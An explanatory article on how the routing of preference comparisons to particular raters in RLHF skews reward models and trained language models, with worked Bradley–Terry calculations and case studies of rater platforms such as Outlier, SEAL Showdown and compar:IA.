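# How personalized routing of feedback tasks changes whose values a model learns

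## Preference comparisons, raters and the meaning of skew

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of a text, using a very large body of writing. They then usually train it on example answers that people wrote, and after that on human judgments of its own output. The standard judgment is the preference comparison, in which a person sees two responses to one prompt and says which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the family of methods that uses many of these choices to change how the model behaves.

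A rater is anyone who answers a comparison, whether a paid worker, a physician or a user who clicked on one of two replies. The rater pool is everyone whose answers can enter the training data at a given time. Raters rarely get comparisons at random. They pick their own tasks, pass or fail entrance tests, or receive tasks that fit their background, and each of these changes who answers which question. Few studies have directly examined the consequences in preference training, so much of the evidence comes from older crowdsourcing research, simulations and calculation.

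### From one comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's response. The rater may have cared about the right name, liked the caution, or simply liked longer answers, and the recorded choice would be the same in each case.

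Many datasets record slightly more than which response a rater chose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of the same name, with over 40,000 comparisons, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Three to five raters judged each pair on six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Developers commonly reduce such grades to a winner and a loser before training, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey. Professional workforces supply the data for the most popular models, and some products also show users two replies side by side and record which one they pick. Little of this data is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

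The next step turns choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

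The formula includes scores for responses but no term for the rater. As Liu and colleagues point out, this amounts to assuming that all raters share one underlying set of preferences. The formula treats choices from a thousand engineers the same way as choices from a thousand nurses.

Developers then train a reward model to produce these scores. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts this network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model can then score responses that no person has seen, so a limited number of human choices can steer a model across a wide range of prompts.

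Finally comes the update of the language model itself. It writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm, often one called proximal policy optimization, makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved and τ sets the price of moving them. Without that price the language model tends to drift towards whatever errors the reward model contains, and to exploit them.

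Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. For the best possible language model under the objective above, the score gap between two responses equals τ times the gap in how much training has raised each one's log-probability. Developers can therefore substitute this quantity for the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it still assumes one shared set of scores, so it gives no protection against a lopsided choice of raters.

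### Routing

Routing is whatever determines which rater answers which comparison, including the rater's own choice. It takes four main forms. Under self-selection, people choose which tasks to take or which requests to answer, as when a chat user is shown two replies and either picks one or ignores both. Screening admits or removes raters based on a test or their earlier answers. Matching by profile sends a comparison to a rater chosen for recorded traits such as expertise, interests, demographics or past answers. Under algorithmic selection, a program picks the rater whose answer is predicted to be most informative for the reward model.

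Real pipelines mix these methods. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science comparisons, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for comparisons in other languages. This matches raters to tasks by profile and screens them before they start, but a physicist who passes the screen may still choose when and how much to work.

Using an algorithm to select raters has mostly been a research topic. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) noted that standard RLHF systems do not let the learning program choose whom to ask, and reported higher reward in a simulated recommendation task when the program could choose. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chose the comparison and the rater together. Both aim for an accurate reward estimate rather than a representative set of people. *Whose?*, a Stanford textbook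 chapter, treats any such efficiency rule as a decision about whose preferences count, whether or not the engineers think of it that way.

### Skew needs a yardstick

Whether unequal routing biases the result depends on what the result was supposed to represent. Survey researchers have long faced this problem. They start by naming a target population, such as a country's voters, and then build a sampling frame, the list of people they can reach. The mismatch between the two is coverage error, and *TED-On* (2019) stresses that it exists before anyone draws a sample. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for reweighting surveys, describes a magazine that used a frame that ignored the target population and then mispredicted an election.

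The target population is the people whose preferences the developer wants the training signal to represent. The pooled signal is the share of all collected answers that favour one response over another, regardless of who gave them. Skew is the difference between the pooled signal under the actual routing and the pooled signal the target population would give.

The size and direction of the skew depend on whose preferences the answers are meant to represent. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 70% of the collected answers favour response A. If the developer meant to represent the model's users, and 55% of them would favour A, the skew is 15 percentage points towards A. If the developer meant to represent physicians, and 90% of them would favour A, the same answers are skewed 20 points against it. Collecting more answers under the same routing reduces the chance error but doesn't change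 the skew.

Developers often don't state who the target population should be. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis, distinguishes three roles that raters can play, each of which implies a different target population.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. Good raters give the judgments the designers would have given, and the designers may overrule them at will. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in these terms, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". The target population is then a handful of employees, so the raters do not need to resemble the public.

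In the evidence role, raters supply information that the developer lacks. If that information is a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, the developer wants raters who know it. Strictly, the standard is then the correct answer, and competent judges are the target population because they are the best available way to find it. If the information is what a community finds offensive, the developer wants a representative sample of that community or, failing that, unusually good observers of it.

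In the authority role, raters' answers count because the raters have standing to decide, whether or not the answers match some independent truth. Coyne thinks a lone rater could hardly have such standing, but that a random, representative group might act as a "mini-legislature", provided the developer consents to be bound. One objection is that the raters aren't really independent, because the developer hires them and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies and then keep their distance from them. This shows that delegation is possible, but gives little reason to think that developers have done it. In jury learning, one of Coyne's two leading examples, the practitioner still chooses which groups decide and in what proportion.

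*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) describes a study in which people on a campus in Bangalore compared pairs of chatbot transcripts. In one pair, a man of 35 has a cough, a runny nose and a slight fever. One chatbot recommends rest, fluids, steam and paracetamol if the fever rises. The other prescribes five days of antibiotics, which do nothing for a cold but which Indian doctors often prescribe. Across the cold and two other conditions, most of the 100 participants preferred the chatbot that departed from clinical guidelines. This was a convenience sample at one institution, and nobody trained a model on the answers. But suppose a developer used such answers as preference comparisons. If the developer wanted evidence about correct treatment, it should send the task to physicians, because the public's answers would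 teach the model to overprescribe. The participants, however, were asked "Which bot's advice would you accept?" Physicians are the wrong people to ask what patients will accept, so routing that question to them would create the skew.

For a political case, take Coyne's own example: should a model state who won the 2020 US presidential election, or decline to answer? Specialists in election law could certainly judge which response gets the result right, and under the evidence role they are a sensible choice. Coyne nevertheless assigns this comparison to the authority role, because whether a widely used system should speak or stay silent on such a matter is a question of democratic legitimacy. Expertise in election law confers no right to settle that for everyone else. (One could reply that refusing to state a plain fact is itself a factual failing, and a developer who thinks so will route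 the task differently.)

Some political measures depend on approval from both sides, not on the share of all raters who approve. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) uses such a measure, with 208,152 evaluations by 7,434 participants. In a pool that is 90% liberal, a response that every liberal approves and every conservative rejects would score 90% on overall approval but do badly on balance.

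### Differences of skill and differences of value

Raters can disagree because some are more often correct, or because they want different things. Routing works very differently in the two cases.

The standard way to represent skill is to add one number per rater, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

All raters share the same scores r, and β determines how reliably a rater's choices follow them. If A scores 1 higher than B, a rater with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses at random. Less skilled raters move the pooled preference for A towards 50%, but never below it as long as their β is above zero. Sending more work to skilled raters therefore strengthens that preference without reversing it.

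When groups of raters differ in values, the scores themselves differ. A response that leads by 1 for one group may trail by 1 for another, so that 73% of the first group and 27% of the second prefer it. Which response wins can then depend on the mix of raters.

In preference comparisons, a shared mistake looks just like a shared value. Most of the Bangalore participants leaned against the guidelines, and comparisons alone cannot reveal whether they misunderstood antibiotics or wanted something from medical care that the guidelines ignore. Giving participants more information can help distinguish the two. When Raghunath and colleagues showed 100 new participants a version of the guideline advice with a short explanation, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds, preferences shifted towards it. Lack of knowledge therefore probably explains at least part of the original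 gap, though the explanation also acknowledged local practice and may have persuaded people partly by its tact.

Raters can differ in their values even when all of them are experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health after a joint 90-minute calibration session. Their agreement was poor on all eight criteria. On whether a response kept to proper boundaries, one psychiatrist gave a 2 out of 5 to 163 of the 170 responses that a colleague had given a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was content if the response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. A study of three people rating single responses cannot establish how common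 such splits are, but it does show that when a task is sent to a psychiatrist, the rating may depend on which psychiatrist receives it.

Some disagreements have no losing side. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Their 20 Malaysian participants could accept as many responses as they liked, and on 79% of 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses each won majority support. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted each one independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would show the same pattern. The participants' written reasons, which sometimes rest on coherent local or practical considerations, are stronger evidence.

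Some answers reflect neither a rater's skill nor their values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions instead of cancelling out, and that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If routing gives such raters more of some kinds of comparison than others, their answers will shift the pooled signal on those comparisons without reflecting opinions they hold.

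## How routing changes the combined signal

A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry formula reduces each pair of responses to one number, the fraction of answers that favour the first. Routing can change this fraction even if no rater changes their mind, and the size of the change is easy to calculate for a single pair. How a reward model fits a whole set of these fractions is less obvious. Several theorems describe this, though none deals with routing directly.

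### One pair of responses

Divide the raters into groups and take one pair of responses. A group's routing share, w, is the fraction of the answers on this pair that come from that group. Its preference rate, p, is the fraction of the group that prefers the first response. Then

pooled signal = sum over groups of w × p

The target population's own figure is the same sum with each group's share of the population, π, instead of w. Subtracting it gives the skew:

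skew = sum over groups of (w − π) × p

With only two groups, A and B, this becomes

skew = (w(A) − π(A)) × (p(A) − p(B))

So the skew is group A's excess share multiplied by the gap between the two groups. A badly unbalanced rater pool causes no skew on a pair where the groups agree, while even a mild imbalance matters if the gap is large.

Suppose the target population is half group A and half group B, and one of two responses is more cautious. If 80% of A and 30% of B prefer the cautious response, the population rate is 55%. If B supplies 80% of the answers, the pooled rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, which is 15 percentage points below the population rate. Most answers favor the less cautious response once A supplies less than 40% of them, ten points below its share of the population.

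Later steps can magnify this. The cautious response's Bradley–Terry score goes from 0.20 ahead to 0.41 behind. Under the training objective described earlier, the optimal language model multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales. If the starting model writes each response half the time and τ is 0.1, the trained model writes the cautious one 88% of the time with the population's signal and 2% of the time with the skewed one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how training methods combine conflicting judgments, that even a small score gap can shift a lot of probability when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak.

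Majority voting also magnifies the skew. Suppose five raters answer each such pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. The cautious response would win 59% of pairs with representative raters and 32% with the skewed ones, so a 15-point gap grows to about 28 points.

In practice, many pairs get only one answer, so a group's share of the answers is either 0 or 1. The formula still works if w is the probability that routing sends the pair to that group, but it then describes the average over many similar pairs.

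### Three ways for the shares to go wrong

In the simplest case, each group's share of the feedback is wrong by the same amount on every task, so the answers all represent the same wrong population. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

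The customers in that story don't resemble all applicants, and better routing would fix that skew. But high-income students could easily be a majority of applicants too, and then a perfectly representative pool would still vote the grant down, because comparisons record which response a person prefers and not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone.

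Even a tiny constant error can decide which response a model gives. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three types of people and three responses. Each type has a preference on only one pair of responses. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the second and third types are equally common, a model that maximises the fitted reward always gives response 1 when the first type makes up slightly less than a third of the raters, and always gives response 2 when it makes up slightly more.

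Each group's share of the comparisons can also vary with the topic. Suppose nurses answer the medical comparisons and engineers the programming ones. The same group still judges every pair of responses to a given prompt, so a reward model that could score each prompt independently would learn nurses' preferences about medicine and engineers' preferences about code, which may be what the developer wants. But real reward models use the same parameters for every prompt, so a preference that engineers express on code, such as for long answers, can carry over to medicine.

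The problem is worse when the shares vary between pairs of responses to the same prompt. This can happen when raters see both responses before deciding whether to answer, or when a program picks a rater for each pair separately. The combined answers may describe preferences that no population could hold, as the next example shows.

Finally, the decision to answer can depend on the opinion itself. The formula treats p as the preference rate of a whole group, which is right only if the members who answer have the same preferences as those who don't. Suppose people who dislike the cautious response are twice as likely to answer, perhaps because caution annoys them. Of every 100 people, 55 prefer it and 45 don't, and the 45 count double, so the pooled signal is 55/(55 + 90), or 38%. A developer might respond with a quota that takes half the answers from each group. The cautious response would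 then get 67% in group A and 18% in group B, for an average of 42%, which is still 13 points below the true rate of 55% even though the groups are equally represented.

### A cycle that nobody believes in

Suppose a population, again half group A and half group B, compares three responses to one prompt, X, Y and Z. Group A prefers X to Y and Y to Z with odds of 4 to 1 each, so its odds for X over Z are 16 to 1. Group B has the reverse ranking with the same odds, so the population is tied on every pair. Now suppose group A supplies 75% of the answers on X–Y and Y–Z, but only 25% on X–Z.

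| Pair | Group A | Group B | Population | A's routing share | Pooled signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 80% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| Y over Z | 80% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| X over Z | 94% | 6% | 50% | 25% | 28% |

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X with 72% of the answers. This cycle arises entirely because the mixture of the two groups changes between pairs. Neither group has cyclic preferences, and no fixed mixture of the two would produce a cycle. If A supplied more than half the answers on every pair, all three majorities would follow A's ranking, and if it supplied less than half, they would all follow B's.

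Cycles can arise without routing. Munos and colleagues give an example of three people, each with a consistent ranking, whose combined votes form a cycle with a two-thirds majority at every step. Finding a cycle is therefore a reason to suspect routing, but doesn't prove it on its own.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, so it can't reproduce the cycle. When each pair has the same number of answers, the best-fitting scores are about −0.09 for X, 0 for Y and 0.09 for Z. Z ranks first, and the fitted model gives it a 52% chance of beating Y, although 65% of the answers comparing the two preferred Y. The population the developer wanted to represent had no preference between any two of the options.

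### Why Z comes first

Add up each response's winning fractions:

- X: 0.65 + 0.28 = 0.93
- Y: 0.35 + 0.65 = 1.00
- Z: 0.35 + 0.72 = 1.07

The fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as these totals. A voting rule called the Borda count also ranks options by their average success against the others, up to a rescaling. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses this way.

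At the best fit, slightly raising or lowering any one score cannot improve the match to the data. This condition requires each response's predicted win total to equal its actual win total. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, because it improves the response's chances against every opponent. So a response with more actual wins must end up with a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity, which predates language models, to the mathematician Zermelo; Bradley and Terry, among others, later rediscovered it.

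Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. They also assume a single distribution of "hidden context", their term for anything that affects an answer but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. Routing breaks this last assumption, because if group A answers one pair and group B another, there is no single distribution.

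As stated, their theorem therefore does not cover the X–Y–Z example, and the paper does not discuss routing that differs between pairs. But the proof does not depend on where the preference probabilities come from. It needs one probability for each pair, with the chance of X over Y and the chance of Y over X adding to 1, and pooled signals meet that condition under any routing. So the conclusion carries over, though this is an inference from the proof and not a published result. The fit ranks responses by their Borda count in the routed answers, which may not match the Borda count in any population.

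The same paper includes an experiment that shows the effect of mixing in real preference data, although the data mix instructions rather than rater groups. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on pairs in which one response gave in to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to extract harmful content) and the other was safe. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52% of cases, the harmlessness model in 4%, and the combined model in 25%, a compromise that nobody had deliberately chosen.

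Some developers first reduce the answers on each pair to a single majority label. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts the head-to-head contests each response wins. In the example with X, Y and Z, each response wins one contest, so all three tie, which happens to be correct here. In the two-response example, where 40% of the answers favor caution, the same step would leave only a label against it.

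### How often each response appears

With uniform sampling, the Borda result gives every opposing response the same weight. In practice, a language model writes the responses, and it writes some far more often than others. Halpern and colleagues also state the theorem for this case, where a response's score is its chance of beating an opponent drawn from the distribution that supplied the responses.

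The mix of responses the model writes can change which one wins. If the model writes Y half the time and X and Z a quarter of the time each, then with the pooled signals in the table, X beats a random opponent 52% of the time, Y 50% and Z 48%, counting identical responses as ties. This reverses the ranking, even though the raters and their answers are the same. Two wordings of Y among four candidate responses would be enough to cause the reversal. Halpern and colleagues discuss this weakness at length because language models produce near-duplicates very often.

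Munos and colleagues prove that such dependence arises whenever the Bradley–Terry formula can't reproduce the preferences exactly. For any distribution of responses that leaves a pair misfitted, another distribution over the same responses gives different score gaps. The argument starts from the matching condition above, under which the fit gets each response's *average* win rate right. If it gets one pair wrong, errors on other pairs must be compensating. When one response in the misfitted pair becomes more common, the errors no longer cancel, so the scores have to change.

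Munos and colleagues assume unlimited data, unconstrained scores, two responses drawn independently from the same distribution, and a randomly chosen human whose identity is independent of the pair. Routing violates the last assumption. As before, the algebra depends only on the pairwise probabilities, so the theorem extends to pooled signals, though they don't take that step.

Routing can also produce data that a Bradley–Terry model can't fit, which makes the result depend on sampling. If a population is tied on every pair, equal scores fit exactly and it doesn't matter how often Y is sampled. Once routing has produced rates of 65%, 65% and 28%, no set of scores fits, and how often Y is sampled determines the winner.

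### The fit as a weighted compromise

Besides changing who answers, routing changes how many answers each pair receives, because raters favor some tasks and avoid others.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows exactly how these counts affect the Bradley–Terry fit. The fit is the set of scores that minimizes the average mismatch between the fitted and observed probabilities for each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. The mismatch is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The theorem assumes that the comparisons are independent draws from one fixed distribution but assumes nothing about how people arrived at their answers, so it covers routed data without modification. The preferences it describes are then the pooled signals.

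In the X–Y–Z example, if the percentages stay fixed and X–Y and Y–Z each get 100 answers, the ranking depends on how many answers X–Z gets. Z comes first with 100, the three responses tie with 68, and X comes first with 50. A developer could therefore reverse the ranking by changing the pay for one type of task, if that changed how many answers it got.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes the geometry using the log-odds for each pair, which is the score gap that would fit that pair perfectly on its own. Exact scores exist if and only if these log-odds add up to zero around every cycle. In the example they are 0.62 for X over Y, 0.62 for Y over Z and 0.95 for Z over X, which add up to 2.19. When exact scores don't exist, the fit is approximately a weighted least-squares projection, which keeps the part of the log-odds that scores can represent and discards the circular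 part. Here the circular part accounts for about 96% of the log-odds' total squared size, so the ranking that puts Z first depends on the small remainder.

Xing's approximation requires that a chain of comparisons connect all the responses, that every compared pair keep a positive share of the data, and that the log-odds be small. The log-odds aren't especially small here, but the approximation still gives Z a score of 0.11, compared with the exact score of 0.09.

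Xing studies attention. A careful rater may detect a difference that a hurried one misses, and if people attend more closely to some pairs than to others, the scores can come out in the wrong order. The same mathematics applies to routing by skill, which can't reverse the majority on a single pair but can put three responses in the wrong order. Suppose all raters agree that responses P, Q and R deserve scores of 2, 1 and 0. Highly reliable raters (β = 2 in the skill formula) compare Q with R, while much less reliable ones compare P with Q (β = 0.4) and P with R (β = 0.2). The majority is correct on every pair, with 60% choosing P over Q, 60% choosing P over R, and 88% choosing Q over R. But the win totals are 1.20 for P and 1.28 for Q, so the fit ranks Q first, because the most reliable raters judged the pair that Q wins and none of P's pairs.

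Real reward models also can't score each response independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that, when a reward model is linear in fixed features of a response, training can leave it scoring one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. The model has to fit all comparisons with the same parameters, so the more numerous or influential ones outweigh the rest.

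Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model, has the same weakness. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO also finds a compromise weighted by the number of comparisons per pair. The paper constructs a case with three responses worth 2, 3 and 1 and a language model with only one adjustable parameter. If comparisons between the first and third responses greatly outnumber the rest, training makes the first response more likely than the second, which is the best, and average quality falls below that of the untrained model. This happens even with unlimited data from raters with identical values, so unequal counts can be enough to cause the failure. However, a one-parameter model is a toy, and the example doesn't show how often large models fail this way.

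### Dropping the scores does not help

These effects might seem to come from the Bradley–Terry model. In Nash learning, Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one a person would choose. This model can represent cycles, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its predictions don't depend on how often each response appears. They then look for a language model whose responses would be preferred at least half the time over those of any other model.

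*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) finds that Nash learning has an advantage over RLHF and direct preference optimization in distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best average benefit a model could give its users and the average benefit it does give them. Nash learning keeps the best achievable guarantee however developers sample the comparison pairs, while distortion under the other two methods can grow without limit depending on the sampling.

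But this robustness applies only to which pairs appear. A preference model trained on the routed answers would learn their percentages, 65%, 65% and 28%, quite accurately. Nash learning would then mix the three responses, with Y at 42% and X and Z at 29% each, which at least avoids falsely picking a single winner. The example with the cautious response has no cycle to reveal the problem. The preference model would learn 40%, and Nash learning with no penalty for moving would produce the bolder response every time, even though 55% of the population prefers the cautious one.

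### When unequal routing does no harm

For any one pair, a single condition covers all the cases above. Treat every person in the target population as a group of one. Then

skew = covariance(chance of answering, preference) / average chance of answering

where preference is 1 for people who favour the first response and 0 for everyone else. The skew is zero exactly when the chance of answering this pair is uncorrelated with the answer a person would give. Random assignment achieves this if the people assigned actually respond. So does any routing at all on a pair where everyone agrees, and so does routing by a trait that has nothing to do with the preference, such as time zone on a question about arithmetic. With three or more groups, errors in the shares may also happen to cancel, but a developer has no reason to count on that.

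Routing may depend on traits related to the preference if the developer records and accounts for them, for instance by reweighting the answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) states a version of this assumption for a method that trains one model to serve many overlapping groups of users. Its guarantees require, first, that each person who answers is an independent draw from the population that will use the model. Second, the choice of pair may depend on what the system knows about that person and on earlier answers, but not on anything else about what the person wants. Matching by profile can meet the second requirement if the system keeps every trait it used. Raters who pick the questions they feel strongly about will usually violate it.

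A developer who needs only the right order of responses can tolerate some skew. The cautious response keeps its majority as long as group A supplies more than 40% of the answers. If raters differ only in skill and every pair gets the same mixture of skilled and unskilled raters, sampling all pairs equally preserves the true ranking, because a better response does better against every other response. The gaps between scores will still be wrong, which affects the trained model.

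Pukdee and colleagues show that unequal counts also do not distort the fit if the Bradley–Terry formula can represent the preferences in the data exactly and the reward model can express the necessary scores. The fit then recovers those preferences on every compared pair, however often each pair appears. But the preferences in the data may not be representative. If people are more likely to answer when they prefer a particular response, by the same factor whatever the alternative, the extra answers raise that response's score. The resulting scores are wrong, even though the formula fits the routed answers as well as it would have fitted representative ones and no cycle appears.

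A good fit therefore cannot show that the raters were representative. Checking that requires a record of who received each comparison and who declined it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes an audit framework, notes that the datasets available for analysis typically contain prompts, responses and choices, often with timestamps, but often lack detailed routing logs. Without those logs, nobody outside the company can calculate a routing share.

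## Raters who choose their own tasks

People who choose their own work can drop out at several points before their answers reach a training set. They may never join the platform, or they may join and open other tasks. They may skip a comparison or, inside a product, ignore a request for feedback. They also often decide what to ask the model, which determines the responses they judge.

Small differences at each point compound, even if a developer who examined any single stage might think them too small to matter. Suppose that in the earlier population, the 55% who prefer the cautious response are 10% less likely than everyone else to get through each of five such points. They are then 59% as likely to answer (0.9 to the fifth power), and only 42% of the collected answers favour caution.

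### Joining a platform and opening a task

Researchers often recruit raters through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies. They can set quotas for traits that Prolific records, but its members may still differ from the public in other ways. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a Prolific sample matched to US adults on gender, age and political party. Hispanic people made up 6% of the sample, compared with 19% of the public, and Protestants made up 31%, compared with 46%. The participants were also more optimistic about AI than the public. Few developers would think to balance a sample for this optimism, and it could easily affect how people judge a chatbot.

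Raters who have joined a platform also choose which tasks to open. In a German study of a voting-advice chatbot, *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), 88% of the 331 Prolific participants had already used the country's popular voting-advice website, against an estimated 37% of eligible voters. The task probably attracted people who like such tools. But the participants' median age was 30, and Prolific's German members may use the website more than other voters do, whatever the task. The study counts only the 350 people who signed up, not those who saw the task and passed it over, so it can't separate the two explanations.

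Older crowdsourcing records have the same gap. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2017) analysed 27 million small tasks, such as flagging inappropriate images, that over 70,000 workers completed between 2012 and 2016. Workers usually picked tasks that interested them. For each completed task, the data included the worker's identifier, location and answer, the start and end times, and a score from test questions. The data did not include pay, which presumably affects what people pick. The fields listed in the paper also leave out tasks that a worker saw and passed over, so there is no way to tell whether a worker rejected a task or never saw it.

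### Outlier's marketplace

Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI, pays contributors to produce training data. Outlier's *Your expertise, your choice* (2026) describes its Marketplace, a page where contributors browse open projects, read the requirements and choose which to work on. Each contributor sees projects that match their verified skills, and can take a screening for another skill to unlock more. Outlier previously relied more on automatically matching contributors to projects, but most contributors now have access to the Marketplace.

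Contributors therefore choose from a list that their profile and test results have narrowed. Someone with verified skills in coding and none in medicine would see coding projects, and their preferences would only affect which of those they chose. According to Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025), contributors can name a back-up project, and those in a programme for top contributors get additional earning opportunities. This could give top contributors a larger share of the answers. Outlier has also tested a feature called Expert Match that lets customers search for contributors, screen them and invite them to a project, though contributors can decline.

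Outlier argues that work improves when people pick projects that match their background. That is plausible for tasks that depend on skill, though the company gives no measurements.

None of these announcements mentions preference comparisons, though Outlier lists coding, creative writing, reasoning and translation as kinds of work, and some of those projects may well ask contributors to compare responses. Outlier gives no figures for how many people see, open or decline a project, and doesn't explain how it calculates a match.

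### Skipping a comparison

Scale AI discloses more about a separate set of comparisons by Outlier contributors. SEAL Showdown is a public ranking of language models based on votes cast inside a chat app that contributors can use for free. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), Scale AI product manager Janie Gu says participation is "voluntary and unpaid", with the free access as a perk. Gu (2025) explains in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that contributors can opt out of voting altogether or skip any single request.

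Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) says that users must decide whether to skip before they see either response, so the decision can't depend on the responses. This rules out one of the more damaging patterns described earlier. However, one of the two responses always comes from the model the user was already talking to, and someone annoyed with that model may be more eager to see an alternative than someone who is content.

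Under the same design, Showdown's users choose which model to chat with and are then offered only pairs that include it. If people who like short answers drift towards one model, they will supply a larger share of the ratings on pairs that include that model than on other pairs. The mix of raters then changes from pair to pair, as in the example of X, Y and Z. Scale AI's version of the Bradley–Terry formula includes a term for being the user's current model, which can remove an average advantage or disadvantage from that position but doesn't make the raters of different pairs alike.

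Gu presents Showdown as more representative than rankings that rely on hobbyists. Its users come from more than 100 countries, and about 60% of them have made three comparisons or fewer, so enthusiasts don't dominate the votes. But 89% have a college degree, 57% have an advanced or professional degree, and 5% stopped at high school or earlier. Their median age is 31. Scale AI promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking and to hold back very similar data for 60 days, after which the similar data could reach developers.

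The French government's comparison site makes the opposite trade-off. Visitors need no account, so it is easy to take part, but the site has no record of their age, education or politics. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. These totals don't give a response rate, because one conversation can contain several prompts. Visitors read both responses before deciding whether to vote, so people who find a pair dull or equally bad may leave without voting. The site publishes conversations and votes as separate datasets, which should let researchers check whether the conversations that ended in a vote differ from the rest. It withholds about 5% of conversations because they seem to contain personal data, which probably removes more conversations about health or family than about physics.

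### Choosing what to ask

On all these sites, the person who writes the prompt also votes on the two responses, and nobody else judges that pair. The developer therefore learns how programmers judge answers to programmers' questions, but little about how they would judge answers to other people's questions.

The mix of questions reflects who chooses to take part. Coding makes up 12.4% of Showdown's prompts. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary, reports that about 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming in June 2025. The two figures come from different classification schemes, so the threefold gap is only rough. On the French site, science and education account for 32% of prompts, which Termignon and colleagues tentatively attribute to heavy use in schools. A national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in over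 1.5 million students during 2026, enough to change the rater pool even if the site stayed the same.

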